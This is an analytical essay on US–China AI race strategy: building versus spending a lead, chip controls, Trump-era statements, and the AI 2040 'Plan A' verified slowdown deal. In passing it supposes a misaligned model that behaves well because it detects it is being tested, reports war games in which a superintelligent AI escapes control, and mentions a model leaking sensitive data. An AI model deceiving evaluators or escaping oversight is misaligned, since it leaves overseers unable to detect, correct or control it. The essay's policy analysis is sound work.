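METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier pace gives some support to a factor of 2, but it compares Anthropic only with its own past. The factor would be 2 only if Chinese developers hadn't sped up as well, and Anthropic itself says those developers use American models to speed up their research.

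### Racing to afford not to race

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Amodei supply different parts of one argument. The greatest danger comes when AI does most of the research on AI. Extra time is most valuable in that period, but a country with a close rival would risk too much by taking it. A country should therefore enter the period with a long lead and then slow down. An awkward consequence is that it has to hurry now to build that lead.

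Whether widening a lead brings dangerous AI closer depends on how the country does it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries move at the same speed. If chip controls cut China's speed in half, the six months of work separating the two will take China twelve months. The controls will have doubled the lead without moving American companies any closer to dangerous AI.

Now suppose that American companies instead double their own speed for six months. The lead again grows to twelve months, but the companies have made a year's progress in half a year, so dangerous AI is six months closer. For safety, the six months added to the lead roughly offset the six months of preparation lost, unless the later months are worth more. Amodei gives some reason to think they are, since researchers learn more about alignment from stronger models. But this relies on an uncertain assumption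 about how alignment research works, which doesn't follow from being ahead.

Most of Anthropic's proposals in May hold China back rather than speed America up, so this problem largely doesn't apply to them. It does apply to Anthropic's main business, because the company builds frontier models at least as fast as its competitors. The argument also gives any American company an excuse to describe its own speed as a contribution to safety.

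A harder problem is knowing when to stop widening the lead. Aschenbrenner would spend six months of it in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when he also thinks a few months could decide who dominates the world militarily. These positions are consistent if the lead is two years, but a president who believed him about the military stakes would find it very hard to give up even a quarter of that lead. In AI 2027, the president regains an advantage and then refuses to spend any more of it. Anthropic rejects the idea that the contest has a finish line and expects an ongoing struggle for advantage. That is probably more realistic, but it leaves no obvious point at which the United States has won and can relax.

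Anyone who wants to build a lead and spend it later should therefore say in advance what would make them start spending it, such as a level of capability or a type of incident. Amodei comes closest to this. He names two developments that have already happened and calls for a slowdown because of them, without waiting for the lead to reach 12 months. This is some evidence that people who favour building a lead will eventually stop widening it, though so far he has only called for a slowdown.

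### Whether widening the lead speeds China up

Trying to get further ahead might make China go faster, for example by building up its own chip industry sooner or finding algorithms that need less compute.

Anthropic replies that China's big state chip programmes began years before the export controls and still haven't closed the gap. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also replies that developers find algorithmic improvements by running experiments, which take compute. A company short of chips will therefore usually discover less, however hard it tries.

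The second reply seems right, if limited, and it gets stronger as AI does more of the research, because the AI researchers need chips too. The first shows that China hasn't caught up, but not quite that the controls didn't speed up its efforts to make its own chips. On that point, Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of getting the restricted chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, China will build its own chip industry at the same pace whether or not America sells to it. But someone who wants to buy American chips has an obvious reason to say that selling them does no harm.

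Anthropic also suggests that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media. But *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an account of conversations in China in which scientists, investors and business people showed the same "quiet confidence". They pointed to national plans for making chips and building data centres, though their confidence may be misplaced.

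None of this addresses the rival's motive. A government that learns its rival is seeking a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage may decide to try much harder, or to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous race it describes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, without saying which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much, or for how long.

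Aschenbrenner answers that China will make an all-out effort anyway. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he predicts that its leaders will notice the leaps in capability and the trillion-dollar data centres, and will work out for themselves what it would mean to be behind. This is plausible, and it means that China would race even if Americans talked less about a race. But how fast and how recklessly it raced could still depend on what the United States did.

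Aschenbrenner's plan looks most likely to fail at the end, when the United States is clearly winning and offers China a deal. He assumes that China will see it has no other option. Yet he also expects strong incentives to attack data centres before the lead becomes permanent, and wants to make the offer partly to prevent such attacks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place. If Salib is right, a long lead gives the United States time to slow down but may not produce the settlement Aschenbrenner wants afterwards.

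### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. Tighter chip controls and a ban on distillation would hurt its Chinese competitors, whatever the effect on safety. A slowdown in which no company loses "commercial advantage" would also tend to preserve the current ranking of companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is at the top of that ranking, has had two consecutive profitable quarters, and is preparing to go public with talk of a $30 trillion market.

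Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have for years promoted the idea of a race with China. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Aschenbrenner had a stake as well. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he had founded an investment firm focused on human-level AI by the time he published his essay.

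This interest explains the May paper better than the September essay. A company about to go public has little to gain from telling investors that its product should improve more slowly. Karpf also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, though as competitors they should have objected if it were only a way to lock in first place. This is weak evidence, because a favourable response commits them to very little.

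Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a companion piece, he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. He also attacks the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. Amodei partly concedes this by asking governments to require the same access at every other frontier company. Until they do, a company that is ahead decides for itself whether and how much to slow down.

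## The case for keeping full speed

David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI czar, thinks companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down. He replied to Amodei's September proposal within a day. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes his message to developers whose unreleased models scare them. He supports their decision to be responsible, but tells them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected regulatory capture, meaning that an established company wants rules that hold back newer rivals.

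The Trump administration doesn't want the country as a whole to slow down. There are four main arguments for its position. The lead is too small to give up any of it. A month lost now will set the country back further once AI does AI research. A dominant China is a more certain danger than misaligned AI. And developers learn to make AI safe by building and using it, so they would learn little by slowing down.

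### Trump's statements from September to November

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

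A day later Trump was much harsher. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports posts in which he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview and told the audience over the speaker that the robots wouldn't be taking over. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) adds that Trump thought any slowdown would squander the lead over China.

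By early November, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, Trump's tone had softened. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he doesn't mind guardrails as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include strong American laws, while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation", which would mainly mean international rules. In both versions he also rejected anything that would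 "control and stifle" superintelligence, so he would probably dislike a national speed limit. By the next day he was saying that he and China's president wanted to cooperate on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

Trump now admits there is a danger, but his position has changed less than it appears. He had already allowed for guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax, and in November he still made keeping up with China a condition.

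### "A gift to China"

The commentator Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by producing the open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and modify) that everyone else builds on, or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan requires tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw weights that others have already copied. Leavy adds that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

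Trump is the most senior person to make the broader accusation. He posted that only China is happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shares Leavy's concern about open models, though he didn't direct it at Amodei. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent urged Congress to support American open models.

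Leavy's two routes to victory conflict. If an American company released the weights of the country's best model, Chinese developers could download it too, and the United States would lose its lead that day. To keep its lead, the United States can therefore compete for the world's developers only with models some way behind its best, and it could keep doing so if frontier development slowed. Leavy's argument would be stronger if the tests applied to every open model, however weak. But China got ahead in open models while American companies were working at full speed, so speed alone doesn't protect the US position there.

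The Chinese experts whom Qi cites in the state-run Global Times see calls to slow down and calls to keep going as two versions of the same effort to contain China, rather than seeing the proposal as a benefit to China. This is weak evidence about what Beijing really thinks, because a state newspaper would be unlikely to praise Anthropic even if Beijing welcomed the proposal.

### A lead too small to give away

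In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose that lead through overregulation, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Bessent said on The Axios Show that many Chinese models are 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

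According to Bauschard, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, so a small lead allows only a short slowdown. He and Sacks therefore disagree mainly about whether those months are more useful as a lead over China or as time for safety work. If a six-month lead were all that protected the United States from defeat, the country would already be in trouble, because a single theft or one very good Chinese model could erase that lead.

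Bessent also argues that the Chinese are willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In the Axios interview in October, he gave a different reason for China's interest. He said the Chinese hadn't realised how powerful their own open models were, and that one thing that changed their minds was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If fear of their own models also makes the Chinese willing to talk, the talks depend less on the size of the American lead.

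Bessent describes the administration's aim as "safe acceleration". Yet when Axios asked him about executives who fear losing control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." His answer is close to what Sacks told the companies, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country can't spare a month. The national lead would shrink if every leading company took this advice, just as it would under a coordinated slowdown. If only the most worried companies slowed down, the country would keep its lead, but the least worried company would hold it.

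### Whether a lost month costs more later

Suppose AI takes over AI research, and China goes through the same stages as the United States four months later. Under the research multipliers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, those four months are worth 20 ordinary months of algorithmic progress when AI speeds up research by a factor of 5, and 100 when the factor is 25. If the United States pauses for one month at the start, its lead at the later stage is worth 75 ordinary months instead of 100, so a one-month pause seems to have reduced the lead by 25 ordinary months.

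The strength of this argument against ever pausing early depends on the unit used to measure the lead. A one-month pause makes the United States reach every later milestone one month later than it would have. If China's dates stay the same, the lead at each milestone is one month shorter, however steeply progress accelerates. A one-month pause near the end would shorten the lead by the same amount.

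What grows is the value of each month. That applies to safety as well, because researchers with AI help also get more done in a month, provided they can trust the help. Compounding is therefore a reason to save the lead for the period when AI does most of the research, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's plan. It isn't a reason to refuse to spend it at all. (Someone who thinks a few months will decide who dominates the world at that stage will still be reluctant.)

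A month's pause could shrink the American lead by more or less than a month. It might scare off the investors who pay for data centres, leaving American companies with less compute and slower progress afterwards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and stocks slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out. Companies that only slow their progress can keep selling their existing models, which should soften this effect, but investors may be paying for growth. On the other hand, Chinese developers who rely on distilling American models would slow down too, and the lead would then shrink by less than a month.

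### Which danger is more certain

Bessent calls China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, above safety and job losses. In *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he goes further and says that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". His view has some intuitive appeal because states have conquered one another throughout history, whereas no AI has yet taken over a country.

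But a decision about slowing down shouldn't turn on which danger is more likely. It should turn on how much slowing down changes each of them. Say that a slowdown lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by a and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by b, and that the two outcomes would do harm M and D. Slowing down is then better if

a × M > b × D.

In an invented example, full speed carries a 30 percent chance of Chinese dominance and a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a slowdown changes these to 33 and 5 percent. Chinese dominance is far more likely than catastrophe either way, yet the slowdown is the better choice unless dominance would be at least about 1.7 times as bad. Bessent could reply that a slowdown would raise the chance of Chinese dominance by much more than 3 points. To support that, he would have to show how a slowdown of a few months leads to Chinese dominance.

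Bauschard asks Amodei for the same explanation, since Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and mentions AI-driven drones. Bauschard first asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI working in more factories, hospitals and government offices. He also asks how large the lead would be and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

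He then asks how a better model would lead to military dominance. A country that wants AI-driven drones still has to design aircraft, find minerals, build factories, train engineers and move equipment to the battlefield. A few months' lead in models doesn't obviously make up for a weakness in any of these.

This is convincing for drones but less so for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Bauschard gives the example of a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems can't detect the attacks or recover from them, and he accepts that this would be a serious strategic advantage. But the advantage would come from a specific gap between attack and defence, which a government could also close by spending more on defence. Bessent told Axios that the United States needs to worry more about "resilience and defense", and not only about the race for better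 models.

Someone who believes in superintelligence can answer that it would also solve the problems of minerals and factories. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes that powerful, there is no reason to assume the United States will still control it. Being first to build a misaligned system is not a victory, as AI 2027's race ending illustrates.

That reply is weaker if slowing down lets China overtake the United States. If the Chinese system is then misaligned, Americans are no safer than if their own had been, and Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. The possibility of a misaligned American AI is therefore a good reason to slow down while staying ahead, but a weak reason to slow down so much that a more careless rival takes the lead.

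Full speed also carries a military risk. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI that matches humans in every area, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. A longer lead could make this more tempting for China.

### Learning by building

According to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 13 September, Trump also thinks that winning the race would help address the risks of AI. The story contains no explanation of how. Most plausibly, winning would help because developers learn how AI fails by building stronger systems and watching people use them, so a country that slows down has less to study.

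Amodei grants much of this when he says that the models of 2023 were too weak to justify slowing down. Recent incidents support him. In the July attack on Hugging Face, developers saw behaviour that nobody had asked for, and according to Bessent, the Chinese government learned something from the Kimi leak that it hadn't learned from warnings.

This objection applies mainly to a complete stop, though. Developers who halve their speed still train and release stronger models, and they have twice as long to study each one. Whether they learn more this way depends on what limits safety research. Speed helps if researchers mostly lack new failures to study, but if they already have more than they can explain, the next model only adds more. The July incident suggests the latter, since Amodei doesn't think anyone has fixed the fault behind it.

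Learning from accidents also requires people to survive and notice them. The July attack did little damage and was easy to recognise as a failure. If a misaligned model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, its developers would learn nothing from it until it began to misbehave.

### If the lead turned out to be long

If the United States were two years ahead, Sacks's objection would be much weaker, because a three-month stop would leave a lead of 21 months. The fear of Chinese dominance would remain, but mostly as a reason not to waste the lead. Bessent could still be right that nothing would be worse than China pulling away, but a short slowdown would hardly make that more likely.

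Compounding has the same effect however long the lead is. A month's pause shortens the lead by about a month whether the country is two months ahead or twenty-four, although the loss matters less to a country with a long lead.

If slowing down taught little, it would be a waste of time even for a country with no rivals, so this objection doesn't depend on China. Advocates of slowing down can't answer it by pointing to a long lead. They have to show what safety researchers would do with the extra months.

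## The case for slowing only by agreement

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now thinks that a lead of a few months gives safety work far too little time. In its second scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China instead strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this scenario, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

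Another argument for agreement starts from the rival's point of view. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, rivals have to act when a country gets close to building it, however carefully that country proceeds.

### Why the team no longer relies on the lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explains the new plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview. He imagines a US president choosing between five options in 2028 or 2029:

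- Plan D: the companies race each other and China as fast as they can.
- Plan C, or "burn the lead": the government imposes some rules, but only as many as still let the United States beat China.
- Plan B: the same, plus sabotage or other measures to hold China back.
- Plan A: a verified deal with China for a long slowdown.
- Plan S: shut it all down.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 mixes C and B, because OpenBrain uses up its lead while American cyberattacks hold DeepCent back.

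Kokotajlo objects to Plan C mostly because it allows too little time for alignment. Its rules can't delay developers by more than a few months, because otherwise China wins. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, since developers may have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence.

A slowdown by one country also does little about two other dangers that worry him almost as much as losing control of AI. One is a world war, started by a country that sees its rival about to become unbeatable. The other is a few executives or a president gaining control of an army of superintelligent AIs. Both dangers arise in AI 2027's slowdown, where China considers going to war and a small committee ends up in charge.

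The team also wrote short scenarios for plans B, C and D. In these, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

### How Plan A works

The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The deal depends on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments would find them. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could make sure new chips go to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The team estimates that the governments could track down 98.5 percent. They would then move these chips to data centres the other side can inspect.

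Four principles govern what happens there:

1. **Buy time.** Both countries ban intelligence explosions. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, for longer than planned if necessary.
2. **Open research.** Companies publish how they train models and what they run in their research data centres. They keep model weights and customers' conversations private. Scientists and competitors can then spot a dangerous experiment at once, whereas an inspector who came once a month would leave a company a month to cheat.
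3. **Spread capability.** Other companies and countries may catch up, so that nobody has to fear a single overwhelming project.
4. **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing it.

Reversibility matters because the world keeps building chips during the slowdown. Two countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if they started racing again in 2033 with the chips they have by then. To get rid of the extra chips, the team suggests making new ones that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking anyone's homeland. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

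Alexander also gives three reasons why the slowdown lasts about ten years and not fifty. First, deals tend to collapse. The Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years, and the last US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Second, a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, until a few scattered supercomputers are enough to train a dangerous AI.

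Plan A also spends some of the American lead. The United States keeps its advantage in compute, and the deal locks in part of it. But open research gives China the American lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog describes the plan as the United States spending some of its lead "to buy the world several years of alignment research". The United States gets much more delay for each month of lead than it would under Plan C. If it gave up a six-month lead and got a ten-year delay, it would get 20 months of delay for each month of lead.

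### How China might react if the United States slowed alone

The simple arithmetic of a lead assumes that China moves at the same speed whatever the United States does, which is unlikely.

China might slow down as well, without meaning to. Kokotajlo thinks much of its progress comes from copying American ideas, from leaks and spying, and from distillation. He concludes that the most effective way to slow China is for the United States to slow itself. Suppose both countries normally move at the same speed and a share c of China's speed depends on American progress. If the United States slows to a fraction f of its speed, China slows to 1 − c(1 − f). By the time China draws level, a lead of L months has delayed the United States by

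L / (1 − c)

months. With a six-month lead and c = 0.5, that is twelve months instead of six. This is optimistic, because China has less left to copy as it catches up. Even so, copying would have to account for 95 percent of Chinese progress before a six-month lead could pay for the ten years in AI 2040.

China might instead speed up. A government that had half given up on winning could decide to spend more on the race after all.

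A pause by American companies also makes stealing their models more attractive, because a stolen model remains as good as their best for as long as the pause lasts. When they are developing new models at full speed, a stolen one is out of date within months.

The most dangerous possibility is that China doesn't believe the slowdown is real. From Beijing, a company that has stopped releasing new models so it can work on safety looks much like one hiding a breakthrough. A merger of American projects, like the one in AI 2027, would add to the suspicion. China might then respond with sabotage or threats of war to what Americans consider restraint.

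### Whether states would sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should expect such sabotage. (Wang is the executive behind the "AI war" advertisement.) A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower every other state, and one that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals can't accept either outcome, and they can prevent both by means ranging from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. States that understand this will not make an aggressive bid for dominance, because they expect it to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the current situation.

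If they are right, a lead is worth less than both Sacks and Aschenbrenner believe. The United States couldn't use its lead to win outright, so the country would lose less by giving up part of it. The threat of sabotage would also partly protect a leader that slowed down, because a reckless rival couldn't simply race past it.

The main reply is that AI lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, an intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centres through better algorithms, and a rival might not know it had started. Sabotage may also fail to stop it, since developers can keep copies of their weights and move to other data centres. In the AI 2027 scenario, American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project but never stop it. A government considering sabotage would therefore have to risk war on doubtful evidence, and might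 delay its rival by only a few months.

This seems to me a good answer to the claim that mutual sabotage already keeps the peace, but a weaker answer to the idea of setting up such a system on purpose, as Plan A tries to do. Under Plan A, open research would let each government see what the other was doing, and the kill switches would make sabotage much more reliable.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

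Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments will act rationally on that belief. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but conclude from them that racing is a bad idea.

A rational China would see an American bid for superintelligence as a mortal threat and might attack before it succeeded. Racing would also make the AI harder to control. And if the United States did succeed, whoever commanded the AI would face no effective check at home and could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Kokotajlo uses a similar argument to win over national security officials who doubt that AI could take over.

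Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. Verification can do much more good in a trust dilemma because it removes that reason to race.

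Which of these the two countries face depends on what they believe. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that racing against a restrained rival ends in a victory it can control. Say that such a victory is worth V, that the alternative is a disaster costing D, and that mutual restraint counts as zero. The government prefers to race if

p × V > (1 − p) × D.

If a country thinks disaster is four times as bad as victory is good, it races only if it puts the chance of keeping control of AI above 80 percent. Kokotajlo thinks losing control is more likely than not under race conditions, so he puts that chance below 50 percent. Someone who shares Trump's view that the robots won't be taking over could easily put it above 80 percent.

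The trap therefore deters only governments that already believe in it, which is the main reply to Katzke and Futerman. It is also hard to escape alone, because a government that accepts the whole argument may still race if it expects its rival to do so anyway. Holding back would leave it exposed to the same dangers with less influence over them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*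 (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two militaries also agreed to improve their crisis communications.

The two governments didn't even use the same name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

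Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow down. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump again said he was reluctant to add guardrails because the US was ahead.

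Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

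This is much less than Plan A requires, which is a count of every large data centre and a right to inspect them, but it may still be a useful start. Kokotajlo expects the deal to keep hundreds of officials on each side in regular contact, rather than being a treaty that diplomats sign before going home. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly while still spying on each other. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make relations more durable.

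### How China reads American talk of slowing down

Chinese officials publicly welcome the talks. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Some academics sound positive too. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the two leaders' meeting in May with making the handling of AI more pragmatic.

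State media are more suspicious. According to an Asia Times (2026) report before the September summit, they claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries and predicted that the United States would tighten its controls further. The experts in the Global Times likewise saw the American slowdown debate as an argument about how best to contain China.

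None of this shows how Beijing would answer a serious offer to slow down together, because Washington doesn't seem to have made one. Kokotajlo guesses that China's leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as both are true. An alarming incident could change their view of the risk, and a chip shortage could change their view that time favors them. The confident tone of state media supports his guess that they think time is on their side, though state media would probably sound confident anyway. Bessent's story about the Kimi leak suggests they may already be taking loss of control more seriously, but Bessent has an interest in presenting his talks as productive.

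### Objections to Plan A

China might sign an agreement and then cheat. Another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain from signing even if its secret project never succeeded, because slowing the United States would be a victory in itself.

Kokotajlo answers that a secret project would have too little compute to matter for years. The team calculated how fast AI would improve if China smuggled chips to a site under a hydroelectric power station. He adds that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months with what they have now. Anyone worried about the hidden cluster should therefore worry more about the present race.

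An agreement could ease the race and still be unsafe. If progress needs little compute, a party that cheats could win while everyone else waits. Open research makes this worse because a secret project can use everyone else's published discoveries. The scenario tries to limit the problem by steering companies towards progress from more chips, which a hidden project can't copy. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

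Verification doesn't have to cover everything to be useful, but some gaps will be hard to close. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles, because states would have to open sensitive military equipment to inspection. Large data centres are much easier to monitor. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres.

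A government that catches its rival cheating also has to be willing to act. The researcher Tom Davidson points out that if the United States destroyed Chinese data centres, China would destroy American ones, and both economies would by then depend on their data centres. China might bet that the United States wouldn't attack. Kokotajlo replies that destroying compute should also harm the country that does it, since otherwise governments would threaten it even over tariffs. But he concedes that a country might go ahead with superintelligence anyway, betting that the others wouldn't act, and that they could then only hope it went well. He still thinks this would be better than the present course, because people would have had several more years to prepare.

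Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the foreign data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear missiles on submarines survive a first strike, so their owner can wait, but a data centre in Mongolia would not survive one, which creates pressure to act first, possibly during a false alarm. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their politics. Kokotajlo isn't worried about their politics and says other countries would volunteer in return for money and influence. The danger in a crisis seems more serious to me, and it is a reason to prefer the kill switches if engineers can make them trustworthy.

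Davidson would avoid much of the problem by limiting new data centres and allowing more progress in algorithms, so that the countries would have fewer extra chips to race with if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because safer AI may need more compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter than either. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research.

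The largest objection is that no president will do any of this. The team mostly agrees, and puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, and mistakes by regulators are his biggest worry. He thinks it is still worth trying because governments change their minds quickly in a crisis. The team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the players for the United States and China agreed to shut AI down together, though usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. War games are weak evidence about how real leaders would act, but this result supports preparing a deal before leaders want one.

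### The lead as bargaining power

If the aim is an agreement, the lead might be most useful for getting one. Bessent says China is talking because the United States is ahead, and Aschenbrenner would make his offer once American victory is certain.

Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks China may want a deal when it realises that it can't catch up, but he suspects that the United States is less likely to want one, since a country in the lead tends to think that things are going fine. A longer lead lowers China's confidence of winning and raises America's, which makes China more willing to negotiate and the United States less so. The lead therefore helps to secure a deal only if American leaders are frightened enough of their own AI to use it as bargaining power.

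They would also have to offer China something. If Salib is right that China won't accept second place permanently, it will reject any offer to slow down that preserves the whole American lead. Under Plan A, the United States would give China the algorithms and keep some of its compute advantage, and Kokotajlo is open to negotiating the balance between the two.

If the United States uses up its lead by slowing down first, it can't trade that lead for anything, and China has little reason to make concessions for a slowdown that is already happening. But an American government that asks for restraint while racing is hard to believe, which is why Lifland would pause at once.

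Kokotajlo, the joint slowdown plan's main author, has moved in Lifland's direction. He now thinks AI 2040 conceded too much to the idea that the United States can't regulate AI until China does. He would have Americans regulate their own companies first and then approach China if it raced ahead. As a mild, unilateral first step, he suggests letting frontier companies use only 20 percent of their compute for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

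Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop. If the US had a six-month lead, slowing by 25 to 50 percent would also give negotiators one to two years before China caught up, even if China didn't slow at all. But China could drag out the talks and wait for the American lead to disappear, so developing the monitoring technology before slowing down would help.

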